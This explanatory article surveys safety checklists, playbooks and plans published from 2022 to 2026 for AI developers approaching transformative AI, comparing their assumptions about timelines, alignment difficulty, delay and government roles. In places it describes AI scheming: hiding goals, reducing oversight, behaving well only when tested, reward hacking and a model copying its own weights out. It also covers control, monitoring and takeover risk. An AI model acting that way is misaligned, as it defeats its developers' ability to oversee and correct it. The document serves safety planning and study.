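# Published checklists and playbooks for AI developers approaching transformative AI

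## What transformative AI is and why developers were given lists

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did or, in a narrower use of the term, could replace a person in any job that can be done remotely. Between 2022 and 2026, safety researchers and AI company staff published lists of what frontier developers should have in place before such a system exists and while it is coming into use. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable models or models close to them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

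Some of the lists are checklists. *The Checklist* (2024), by Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, sets out the goals that Anthropic or a company in a similar position would have to meet at each stage of capability. Others are playbooks, which make weaker claims. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* (2023), Holden Karnofsky avoided the word "plan" because it suggests that failure is the default and that several particular things must all go right, as in starting a company. He thought the world had a real chance of avoiding catastrophe even with little further effort, and that each measure he described would improve the odds somewhat even without the others.

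### Two meanings of the term

The older meaning also comes from Karnofsky. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This definition is based on the size of the effect on the world, whereas terms such as "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" describe what a system can do. LessWrong's glossary entry *Transformative AI* draws the same contrast.

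A definition based on effects is hard to apply before those effects occur. Luke Muehlhauser reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) examined Karnofsky's examples, such as AI that outperforms people in a wide array of jobs. They objected that it is far from obvious what it would mean for such an advance to cause change on the scale of an industrial revolution.

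Bowman defines transformative AI by its capability, as AI that could be a "drop-in replacement" for a person in any job that people can do remotely, including AI research and development. He chose the term over "artificial general intelligence" because some people reserve that phrase for systems far better than any human, and he wanted a name for an earlier stage.

The two definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose a company builds a system that designs new materials and power plants so well that it remakes energy and manufacturing within twenty years, but that cannot keep a firm's accounts or answer a customer's email. It is transformative in Karnofsky's sense but not in Bowman's, because an employer could not use it as a bookkeeper. The reverse case is less clear. Suppose a developer finished training a model last week that could do every remote job, and has shown it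 to nobody. The model is already transformative in Bowman's sense, but Karnofsky's short definition would not include it yet, because it has not changed the outside world. His longer definition also counts AI that is merely capable of doing, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing major new technologies, and the unreleased model might well qualify.

Bowman's definition is more useful to a company deciding when to tighten its security, because staff can look for the capability before the consequences arrive. Other lists use similar thresholds. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, describes an AI that can replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss of capability. A model could reach that threshold while still failing at many other remote jobs, and for most of the dangers that concern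 these writers, Hobbhahn's threshold is the one that matters.

### Weights, alignment and scheming

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run it. Developers build many of their safeguards around the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests and staff who watch for misuse, so a thief who runs a copy elsewhere avoids them. Bowman gives this as the main reason to guard the weights. Hobbhahn adds that a model might copy its own weights out of the company's systems. Either way, he argues, most other safety work becomes much less useful, because nobody can make sure that the new holder applies it. Karnofsky is more hopeful about imperfect defences, because they can still delay a theft by months, and the thief may also need the developer's software and working procedures.

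Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably act as its developers intend. Much of the difficulty comes from training, in which developers largely reward outputs that a supervisor, human or automatic, scores well. When the supervisor misjudges, training rewards an answer that only looks right, and the model can learn to produce whatever scores well, which researchers call reward hacking. Karnofsky hopes that if supervisors score accurately enough to leave few chances to do well by deceiving them, the model will come to do what they intend, in the ordinary sense of the words. The difficulty of alignment is disputed. Bowman assumes that it takes real effort and gets harder as systems grow more powerful. Karnofsky, writing about systems around human level, found it plausible that the problem is trivial and also that it is fiendishly hard, so developers have to prepare without knowing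 which.

An AI system is scheming when it hides its aims or behaviour from its developers in order to pursue those aims. Hobbhahn's examples include a model that conceals a goal and one that tries to reduce the oversight it is under. Scheming is worse than an ordinary fault because testing may not reveal it. A model that misreads its instructions will misbehave in front of testers, who can then correct it, whereas a scheming model would behave well whenever testers might be looking. Karnofsky described a hypothetical finding that would make the danger concrete. A system misbehaves at first, and its developers train the bad behaviour out until it seems extremely well behaved. Researchers then examine its internal workings and discover that it has been checking each situation for a chance to misbehave in secret. One of Hobbhahn's two minimum conditions, alongside secure weights, is that the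 first AI to greatly speed up research does not scheme successfully. Developers will probably use that AI to do safety research, and if it is deceiving them, they will build everything afterwards on its results.

### How the time for mistakes could shrink

The authors worry most about AI that does AI research. Once a model can do a researcher's job, its developer can run many copies at once, up to the limit of its computing power. The copies look for ways to train a better model on the same computers, or to run more copies on them, and each success provides more or better AI researchers to continue the work. Bowman thinks this could lead from transformative AI to substantially superhuman systems within a few months or years. Karnofsky, drawing on an analysis by Tom Davidson, wrote that "mere months" might separate AI of roughly human level from far more capable AI. *Forecasting the Impacts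 of AI R&D Acceleration*, by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, refers to economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate fit into months.

None of these authors treats the fast case as certain. Karnofsky saw no reason to think AI would probably outpace its supervisors so quickly. He also distinguished a loop that mostly adds more copies of a model from one that mostly makes each copy more capable. He expected the first kind to be easier to manage, since the systems would stay near human level as they multiplied. Hobbhahn reports an objection from Tamay Besiroglu, who argues that hardware could limit the whole process because better software does not by itself supply more chips. Hobbhahn accepts that this is possible but finds self-improvement through software alone plausible. He thinks anyone who gives short timelines even a one-in-ten chance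 should have a plan for them.

Faster AI research would give developers less time to fix safety problems. Suppose a developer learns that its tests missed a dangerous ability. At an ordinary pace, it might have a year to write a better test before a much stronger model arrives. If research ran ten times faster, as in Hobbhahn's example, the same progress would take about five weeks, which is less time than many companies need to hire one security engineer. Safety research could speed up too, and several of the lists depend on that.

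### Why the preparation has to start early

The lists exist because much of what a developer would need takes a long time to build and has to be ready before the need is obvious. Bowman writes that most of the work falls in his first stage, when models are not yet transformative, and that things then are "likely more urgent than they appear". He lists no goals for his last stage, after AI has become broadly superhuman, because he expects that by then a company will either have solved the main safety problems or have failed beyond recovery.

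The problem is clearest with evaluations, the tests developers run to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. Anthropic ranks its safeguards by AI Safety Level, which rises with the danger a model would pose without them. Bowman wants good tests for level 4 ready by the time models reach level 3, and tests for level 5 ready by level 4. He admits that they will seem premature, but it takes many attempts to get a test right. The tests also have to give a positive result before a model becomes dangerous. Otherwise a company may train a model behind moderate security and discover months later, with a better test, that it needed much stronger protection. By then someone may have stolen the weights, and nobody can undo the theft.

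Security takes longer still. For the most capable models, Bowman expects measures such as air gaps, which cut computers off from outside networks and would change how most of a company's researchers do their daily work. He warns that the precautions at the upper levels could be unprecedentedly costly and need long lead times. He gives no figure in years, but his argument holds whenever safeguards take longer to build than the warning lasts. Hobbhahn makes the same point by imagining a company that expects to reach human-level AI by 2027 and will follow his plan as long as it never has to delay by more than three months. Such a company could not use a safeguard that takes four months to build unless work on it had already begun.

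Preparing people and institutions also takes time. Bowman expects engineers' time to stay scarce even once models do much of the work, because developers will not trust the models with full access to their infrastructure. Karnofsky says that the more work people have already done on a line of alignment research, the better the prospects of handing it to AI later. Outside bodies that can judge a company's safety claims need years of competent work before the public and rival companies trust them, and a company that creates its own has a conflict of interest.

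Bowman warns that starting early also has drawbacks. Rules that are too strict can force an unnecessary pause, at great expense and with some loss of credibility, and rules that are too detailed too soon commit staff to busywork on the wrong risks. Hobbhahn, by contrast, found both Bowman's checklist and a 2022 list of Karnofsky's insufficient for the stakes, though he acknowledged that neither was meant as an extensive plan. He asked AI companies to publish their detailed plans, except for secret information, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise them.

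### Where AI stands in late 2026

AI systems at the end of 2026 fall short of Bowman's definition, but they are close enough that developers face the situations the lists describe. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The figure for tasks of four to eight hours was 35%, well below the reliable performance on eight-hour engineering tasks that Hobbhahn had forecast for 2026, though the two measures differ. OpenAI added that people remain central to the work.

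METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) relays METR's main estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the current speed-up to AI, chiefly AI that assists human researchers. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR describes as most informative in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

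Task length, the most widely quoted measure, gives a less settled picture. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a given rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam reports that the length at an 80% success rate rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, but he distrusts the figure. Using data that OpenAI and Google published on real work inside the companies, he calculates that models reach 80% only on tasks of about 16 and 9 minutes. Part of the gap may arise because benchmarks include only work that can be scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

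Bowman expected AI to speed up research very significantly at about the time the first models began to qualify as transformative. If METR is right and a doubling counts as very significant, the speed-up at Anthropic has come before transformative models, and some of the safeguards he assigned to that later stage are already due.

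## The main documents from 2022 to 2026 and what each assumes

The kind of document determines how binding such a deadline is and what happens when a developer leaves an item undone. Bowman presented his stages as one researcher's view. He wrote that nothing in the checklist was a firm commitment on Anthropic's behalf, and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. Anthropic's commitments were in a separate company policy. The documents from these years are plans, playbooks, checklists or safety frameworks, though a document's title does not always show which kind it is.

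### Four kinds of document

In June 2023, Karnofsky distinguished a plan from a playbook by whether failure is the default. He checked his four categories of work against his idea of a playbook by asking what a small improvement in each would do, and what a big success would do if the other three were going badly. Information security did worst on the second question, since he could think only of a somewhat far-fetched case in which it would save the situation by itself. He wrote mainly for people deciding what to work on and told most of them that personal fit was a reasonable guide. He also disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic, which matters because one of his categories is helping a careful AI company succeed.

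Choosing a playbook therefore depends on an estimate of the odds, and Karnofsky knew that many readers thought the odds too low for anything short of a plan. A different weakness appeared when a strategist at BlueDot, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, spent more than 100 hours looking for a plan. The strategist started with about five risks and listed whatever might block each step towards harm, which led to potentially thousands of measures. Many of them conflicted, such as restricting the release of model weights and spreading access to AI widely. The result tended towards what the strategist called "muddle through doing generally good things". Karnofsky's playbook is short enough to avoid the worst of this, but it gives little help to a company that has to choose between two measures needing the same engineers.

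A checklist makes a stronger claim than a playbook, because its author holds that a developer needs to meet the goals by a given stage of AI capability. But it doesn't specify who does the work or in what order. Bowman described his goals as the major topics that Anthropic's more detailed plans would have to cover.

A safety framework is a company's published policy that ties safeguards to measured capabilities. Bowman described the version in force at Anthropic in 2024, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company tested how much risk a model would pose without safeguards, and if it could not show that its safeguards covered the risk, it would stop further deployment, further scaling or both. Because a framework is a rule, it has to work even when the people applying it do not share the worries behind it. Bowman proposed what he called the LeCun Test, after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher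 who is sceptical of such worries. A policy passes if a rival company could adopt it, put someone who thinks the whole subject is nonsense in charge of it, and still behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everyone can see. A playbook does not have to meet this standard because it is written for readers who already want to help.

Hobbhahn's *What's the short timeline plan?* fits two of these categories. It is a plan in Karnofsky's sense because he expected catastrophe by default if a developer missed either of his two minimum conditions, one on weights and one on scheming. His measures for meeting those conditions are closer to a playbook. He called them a "throw the kitchen sink at the problem" approach, with almost no theory behind it, that involves trying different strategies and stacking them.

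If a company installed every monitor that Hobbhahn recommends but guarded its weights badly, it would gain part of the benefit on a playbook's logic, but little by Hobbhahn's own argument about stolen weights. The safest way to classify a list is to look for what its author thinks will happen if one item is missing.

### Lists for a company under competition

The texts from 2022 and 2023 already take a single developer's point of view. Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) follows an imagined company, Magma, as it tries to make its first transformative systems safe. He called such exercises nearcasts because they assume transformative AI arrives in a world much like the present one. In 2023 Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to limit harm from untrustworthy AI, gave a talk called *The current alignment plan and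 how we might improve it*. He wrote afterwards that he had lost sight of how terrible a 10–20% chance of AI takeover is, and that the kind of plan he described was probably not robust enough to meet proper safety standards.

Bowman's September 2024 checklist was a snapshot of discussions inside Anthropic, which he shared with permission, hoping to show outsiders the thinking behind the company's work. He divided it into three chapters according to the abilities of the company's best model. The first, "Preparation", has 19 goals and covers models that Anthropic would place at AI Safety Level 2, 3 or early 4. The second, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", has six goals and begins when models start to qualify as transformative AI (TAI), at level 4. The third, "Life after TAI", has no goals and covers broadly superhuman models at level 5.

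Bowman's division into chapters assumes, as he pointed out, that risk and capability rise together fairly predictably. This isn't guaranteed, because Anthropic defines its safety levels by the protection a model needs, not by what it can do. A model might be dangerous enough for level 5 while still a mediocre researcher, and its developer would then need the strongest safeguards before AI could help build them. Bowman said he took the goals more seriously than the chapters.

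Bowman listed seven assumptions and called none of them certain. The one with the widest effect is that transformative AI, if it is possible, will probably arrive this decade, in a business and political setting not wildly different from that of 2024. Because a company in that setting has to earn money, Bowman wanted alignment methods that would allow a broad release, not just methods that work for an in-house research assistant under heavy expert monitoring. But he expected this setting to change. By the third chapter, he wrote, governments will probably be so heavily involved that the company no longer has to make most of the major decisions.

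Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, objected to that ending in a reply to Bowman. He wanted an explicit final state and an argument that it would be acceptable, and he did not think handing matters to the government was enough. He added that today's proposals may become the government's plan, because officials will probably turn to the people who wrote them.

Hobbhahn posed a narrower problem in January 2025. He wanted to be able to give the best possible answer to his imagined company, which will not delay by more than three months. He was writing in a personal capacity, not for Apollo Research, and called the post low-effort. He published it partly to draw out better answers from others, and suggested that a funder offer a prize for the best one.

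Hobbhahn's answer has two layers, and he thought any plan without the first would very likely end in catastrophe. The first layer starts with keeping a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts) readable. If developers can read and trust that reasoning, their main defence is to monitor it closely; otherwise it is control, which means arrangements designed to prevent serious harm even if the model is trying to cause it. The first layer also includes research on scheming, better evaluations and strong security. The second layer covers improved alignment training, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), more openness about companies' safety reasoning and a safety-first culture. Hobbhahn thought these would reduce the risk substantially but gave them lower priority. He compared the whole list to adding brakes to a car without considering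 seat belts or airbags.

Most of his assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. He assumed that there would be no major breakthrough in alignment techniques, that governments would adopt no major legislation or treaty, and that nobody would be willing to stop racing. He was more hopeful in assuming that there would be one project or a few, almost certainly in the United States and protected by the government and the military, and that company leaders would be trustworthy enough to use their first powerful system for safety research.

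Hobbhahn acknowledged that his assumptions are not fully consistent. He wanted companies to accept higher costs for readable reasoning, up to double for normal uses and five times for high-stakes ones. But he noted that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might also be unwilling to pay that much.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025) is the largest of the company documents. It explains how Google DeepMind chooses among safety methods, and is meant to help build agreement on standards across the field. The approach is designed for AI that matches or exceeds the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The new risks of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, are left to later work. The document addresses misuse by people and misalignment. It sets aside mistakes, in which a system causes harm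 without realising it, and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems with no single one at fault.

The document is a research strategy and does not fit any of the four kinds exactly. For misuse, the company puts the strategy into practice through its Frontier Safety Framework. For misalignment, the document describes two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a model that does not pursue harmful goals, then apply monitoring and access limits in case the training has failed.

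Shah and colleagues' document stands out because it draws a consequence from each background assumption. They saw no fundamental barrier that would stop AI progress at human level, so they planned to use AI to help supervise AI. They thought it plausible that powerful systems would arrive by 2030, so they preferred measures that a company can quickly add to its present training methods, even where other approaches might offer stronger guarantees later. They also thought a runaway acceleration of research plausible, so they expected AI to take on more of the safety work.

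Their fourth assumption is continuity, meaning that capabilities will not leap far ahead while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If this holds, a developer can test its methods on each generation of models and put off preparing for arbitrarily capable systems. But the assumption puts no limit on progress per month. If automated researchers multiplied a company's research effort tenfold in four weeks, a large jump in ability over those weeks would be consistent with continuity. The company could still catch its errors one step at a time, but only if it ran tests often enough to keep up with the growth in inputs and could act on the results within days.

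### Plans that vary the political will

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, October 2025) covers several political settings, whereas Bowman and Hobbhahn each assumed one and asked what a company should do in it. Its five plans (the title omits Plan E) are ordered from most to least political will required. The time available for safety work also shrinks, from about a decade in Plan A to a few months in Plan C. Plan A needs strong international cooperation. In Plan B the US government secures the extra time, and in Plan C a leading AI company uses its own lead over competitors. Plan D is for a small team inside a company that gives it little support and limited computing power.

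Such a series helps people who cannot choose their circumstances. A researcher at an indifferent company may think Plan A is far better but still need Plan D. The series also shows a common mismatch. A list that relies on the leading developer using up its lead is of little use to a team whose managers will not approve any delay.

Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040*, which works out a plan at the cooperative end in far more detail. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the six-author scenario in July 2026 with the subtitle *Plan A*. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast, but the group described *AI 2040* in its announcement as "a recommendation, not a prediction". *AI 2040* projects superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervenes, and describes year by year how the United States and China could delay it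 to 2040.

*AI 2040* makes the unusual assumption that America makes only good choices while every other country behaves realistically, even trying to thwart America when it has a reason to, as Scott Alexander explained in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text but is not one of its named authors, called it a wish list. He hoped readers would use it as a minimum standard, asking whether any politician's AI proposal leads somewhere at least as good. *AI 2040* keeps its ideas about dividing up the galaxies out of the main text so as not to put off policymakers in Washington, but one reader in an online discussion still could not tell whom it was for.

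By Karnofsky's definition this is a plan in the full sense, because the default is bad and several unlikely things have to go right. The team accepts this. In a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one member wrote that the plan probably won't happen because it depends on the US government deciding to change course, but that it is worth proposing to any administration.

The plan also needs alignment to have a particular difficulty. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with a critic that alignment has to be hard enough to justify the agreement and easy enough to solve before the agreement falls apart. The team behind the plan worries that it will fall apart, and one member put the chance that it would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040 at around 50%. They reject Plan S, a full shutdown of AI development, because of the same fragility,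 though one author wrote in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

Other assumptions are harder to find. Richard Ngo, who criticised drafts of the scenario, objected that readers cannot easily tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, pointed to a supplement that separates the two, though this helps only those who read it. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a more serious problem. The scenario assumes that existing companies keep training the models and does not consider a government that takes them over outright, though the commenter thought the political motives for doing so were strong. If AI became the main issue of an election, the candidate with the simplest answer might win, and taking over the companies is simpler than a treaty with China.

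The letters can also mislead, so a reader who sees "Plan B" in an article has to check whose plan it is. Greenblatt's Plan B and the one in *AI 2040* both involve the US government, but Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*, a company's column on the scenario, summarises the *AI 2040* version as sabotaging China.

### The assumptions side by side

The table shows what each author assumed on the four points that most distinguish the lists. A different arrival date can raise some risks and lower others. BlueDot observed the same about speed, noting that a very rapid rise in AI abilities gives people less time to prevent a loss of control, but may also shorten the period in which criminals can use AI to attack software and defenders cannot yet use it to repair the flaws.

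| Document | Arrival date | Difficulty of alignment | Willingness to delay | Role of governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, June 2023 | No date; some time is left to build standards | Between trivial and fiendishly hard | Companies may slow down under voluntary standards | May copy the companies' standards and enforce them abroad |
| Bowman, September 2024 | Transformative AI probably this decade | Takes real effort and gets harder as systems improve | A company will pause if its safeguards fall short | Small at first, dominant once AI is broadly superhuman |
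| Hobbhahn, January 2025 | AI able to replace a top researcher by 2027 | No major breakthrough before then | Three months at most | Protect the leading US project; pass no major new law |
| Shah and colleagues, April 2025 | Powerful AI plausible by 2030 | Grows as AI outstrips its supervisors; manageable if progress is continuous | Outside their technical scope | Needed to complement technical work |
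| Greenblatt, October 2025 | Not what separates the plans | Hard enough that extra time has great value | Varies by plan, from about a decade downwards | Varies, from international cooperation to none |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Superintelligence in 2030 by default | Too hard for a race, solvable in about ten years | About a decade | The United States and China enforce the delay |

Hobbhahn's last column shows how much a single assumption can change. The first commenter on his post pointed out that he assumed governments would not react in time, which leaves nearly everything to the companies and the researchers who can influence them. The commenter thought the assumption reasonable but far from certain. The US government took more interest in AI after ChatGPT than many people had expected, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed American security law within weeks.

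The commenter's list is very different if the government might step in and technical tools alone might not be enough. It includes finding specific people who can explain misalignment to senior officials and having them practise. Trailing companies would need to agree beforehand what to do if one developer gained an insurmountable lead, including whether to merge with it. Researchers would draft proposals for a national or international AI project and develop ways to verify that everyone was obeying the rules. The list also includes demonstrations of dangerous abilities, the only one of these items in Hobbhahn's first layer.

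*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) is a list for a government that goes further and runs the project itself. It includes a geopolitics division to follow rival countries' progress, with response plans for military threats, stolen weights and attempts by insiders to seize power. A separate project would develop ways to check compliance with international agreements, possibly through controls built into AI chips. If the state took over a company that had followed only Hobbhahn's two layers, the monitoring and security work would carry over, but the new managers would have to start the response plans and verification technology from scratch.

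## Staying near the frontier and spending a lead on safety

The first goal on Sam Bowman's checklist is to keep up with the most capable models. He calls this "perhaps our top priority" for the period before transformative AI, subject to safety constraints that may be very demanding. He writes that a company could fall behind by failing to find enough computing power, botching a large training run or missing a change in how the field builds models. Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction* similarly includes helping a careful AI company succeed, which he describes as the trickiest measure on his list, with the largest possible downside.

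Advice to build the technology that one fears needs a justification, and this one has four premises:

- Safety researchers need the most capable models to do their work.
- A careful company near the front can set standards that others copy.
- Its presence adds little to the speed of the whole field.
- When AI becomes dangerous, the company will use whatever lead it has for safety.

A company could satisfy the first two and still do harm if the others turn out false.

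### Access to the most capable models

Bowman thinks a company that falls behind loses most of its opportunity to contribute, partly because researchers learn more from models that resemble the ones they will have to align. He expects them to have such models to study only once AI begins to qualify as transformative. A company with weak models would also have weak automated researchers, and Bowman wants automated researchers of about human level to do much of the alignment work at that stage.

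The obvious objection is that outside researchers can study a model without owning it. They can pay for access to commercial models or download open-weight ones, whose weights are public. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) describes a company that cares little about misalignment. He expects many more people worried about catastrophe to work outside such a company than inside it, and wants the outsiders to produce research that its few safety staff can use.

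But outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model or change how its developer trains the next one. A four-month delay matters little for most experiments on present models, but once AI is speeding up research, a public model could be a poor guide to what the leading company is running internally.

This supports staying near the frontier, but not necessarily leading. Bowman writes "close to" and "at or near", and a company two months behind the leader could do nearly all the research he has in mind. The case for being ahead depends on what the company would do with the lead.

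### Standards that competitors copy

Bowman hopes that a company that stays near the frontier and is demonstrably safe can ease the worry that this level of safety is impossible or commercially impractical. A small laboratory with an outdated model could not do this, because it would not show rivals what safeguards cost on a competitive product. Karnofsky adds that companies find it much easier to copy a working practice, such as a way of protecting model weights, than to invent their own. Revenue from a successful product also pays for alignment research, and employees gain experience that they can later take to other companies or into government.

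The weakness in this premise is that rivals have most reason to copy the least disruptive safeguards. A company that has shown it can operate with filters and monitoring has not shown that it can operate under measures that stop most of its researchers from working normally, which Bowman expects at the highest level of security. These stricter safeguards matter most for transformative AI, and competitors will see the disruption before any benefit.

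Karnofsky takes seriously the related problem that voluntary standards might slow cautious companies and let less cautious ones overtake them. He replies that careless companies may have trouble attracting talented staff and customers. Recent data from Vercel, which routes its users' requests to many developers' models, give limited support to the point about customers. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models dominated paid use, which at least shows that a company with a reputation for caution can sell its products. But the data cover only Vercel's users, and use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch, which suggests that those users want the newest model, whoever makes it.

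### The effect on the speed of the field

A careful company might speed up AI for everyone by showing what is possible and pressing its competitors to respond. Karnofsky thought it could keep this effect small by releasing nothing more advanced than what others had already released, and still make big profits. He also answered the objection that joining such a company makes you part of the problem. He granted that a world in which many worried people build AI seems worse than one in which few do, but argued that most people pushing AI forward do not share the worry at all, so they will not slow down just because the worried people stay out.

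Anthropic's record shows how hard the restraint is to practise. The company made no such promise in Karnofsky's playbook, but it is a natural case to check because Bowman wrote his checklist with it in mind. Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4 in February 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. GPT-4 had led for a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Anthropic took the lead again in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 161 against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, as ProPakistani reported.

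A defender of the company could answer that the margin was tiny. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so one point represents about three and a half weeks of progress. If OpenAI would have reached 161 a month later, Anthropic's release moved the public frontier forward by a month at most. That calculation covers one release and leaves out competitors' responses. A competitor that has just lost first place has a reason to hurry its next model, and nobody has a good measure of how much faster it moves as a result.

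Holding back also looks more expensive than Karnofsky expected. On Vercel's figures, a company that withheld a finished model for two months could miss the period of heaviest demand. It could still follow Karnofsky's rule by releasing a matching model within days of each rival, but it would have to train models as quickly as the leader and keep them ready. This would reduce its effect on the public frontier but would not change the race to train better models.

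### Whether the company will slow down

Karnofsky himself gave the strongest warning about the last premise. Until AI systems are dangerous enough to threaten everyone, he wrote, there is nearly always an argument for moving fast and raising money now to stay relevant and do good later. The argument is hard to resist because it is often sound, and Bowman's first goal relies on a form of it. A company that accepts it in 2024 can accept the same argument in 2027, so someone inside has to notice when it is no longer sound, at a time when the models are earning the most and the competition is closest.

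Karnofsky found it hard to tell reliably whether a company's leaders would do no harm, and saw no failsafe way to decide whom to trust. But he thought the conventional view in 2023 of which companies behaved better was neither useless nor wildly wrong, so people could get the judgment roughly right. However, companies earned those reputations when restraint required little sacrifice, so their conduct then is weaker evidence of what they would do with a trillion-dollar product and a rival a month behind.

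His wife's position at Anthropic matters most here, and she also owned significant equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that this might affect his views, though he did not think readers could safely infer how. Bowman works at Anthropic, so both versions of the argument come from people close to a company that benefits if readers accept it. That doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reason to give more weight to the parts that outsiders can check, such as what the company releases and when. A published promise to pause at a stated level of capability would make the final premise easier to check too.

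### A lead as a budget

A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of its nearest competitor. The developer can spend it by pausing or slowing improvements to its best model. If it pauses for a week while the competitor continues at full speed, the lead shrinks by a week. If it instead gives up a fraction *s* of its normal progress, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/*s* months before the competitor catches up, so a six-month lead lasts a year at half speed.

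Greenblatt's Plans A to E differ in who provides this time. The figures below come from an AI-generated abstract of his October 2025 post.

| Plan | Who provides the time | Time available | What people do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety while AI improves slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Run a focused safety effort |
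| C | The leading AI company, from its own lead | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then hand over to AI quickly and perhaps untidily |
| D | Nobody; a small team inside a company acts on its own | Almost none | Use limited computing power to get safety research done and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Nobody | None | Try to increase political will |

In the same abstract, the estimated risk of AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A, which allows a decade of preparation, to 75% under Plan E, which allows none. These are one researcher's judgments and are not based on experiments, but they show how much he thinks preparation time reduces the risk.

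Greenblatt nevertheless recommends that people concentrate on Plans C and D. A hypothetical example shows how this can make sense. Suppose Plan A has a 5% chance of happening. Because the risk under it is 7%, even perfect safety work within Plan A would reduce total risk by only about a third of a percentage point. Now suppose Plan D has a 40% chance of happening and carries a 50% risk. Cutting that risk to 45% would reduce total risk by two percentage points. This comparison leaves out efforts to make Plan A more likely, which would be very valuable if they succeeded.

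The AI Futures Project made that bet with *AI 2040*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan also calls for spreading power across more companies and countries. That would deliberately shrink any single developer's lead. The careful company in Karnofsky's playbook matters most under Plan C, where no one else provides time for safety work.

### Spending a six-month lead

Suppose a developer finishes a model at the start of January that can do the work of its researchers, and its nearest competitor will have an equivalent model at the start of July. The developer has a 26-week lead, near the middle of Greenblatt's range for Plan C.

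The developer first has to decide when to start spending its lead. If it had stopped a year earlier, its models would have been weaker research assistants, but if it presses on, it may soon be supervising systems it cannot contain. Karnofsky and Bowman both suggest starting at roughly the stage the developer has reached in the example. Karnofsky says a lead of several months could allow huge amounts of automated alignment research with the first roughly human-level systems, and Bowman puts the same work in his second chapter.

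Suppose, then, that the company stops training more capable models and divides the time in the following way, which is only an illustration.

- **Four weeks of testing.** In Bowman's second chapter, developers assess every significant advance, and the safety teams make sure that the safeguards they built earlier behave as expected.
- **Fourteen weeks of research.** Copies of the model work on aligning the next generation. Karnofsky would also have them assess threats, so that if alignment research resists automation, the company at least has strong demonstrations of the danger.
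- **Four weeks of judgment.** Staff check the results and decide whether to train a stronger model, and on what terms.
- **Four weeks in reserve.** The competitor may be closer than the company thinks.

The company might not want to use its most capable model for all of this. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, Karnofsky suggests that his imagined company could train systems with limited abilities, such as ones that do not plan many steps ahead. These would be less useful but also less dangerous.

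If AI makes three-quarters of the work five times faster while the rest, such as people checking results, continues at its old pace, a task that used to take 100 days takes 40: 15 for the faster part and 25 for the rest. Research is then 2.5 times faster overall, so the fourteen weeks yield 35 weeks' worth (about eight months). If people could fully keep up with the machines, they would yield 70 weeks' worth.

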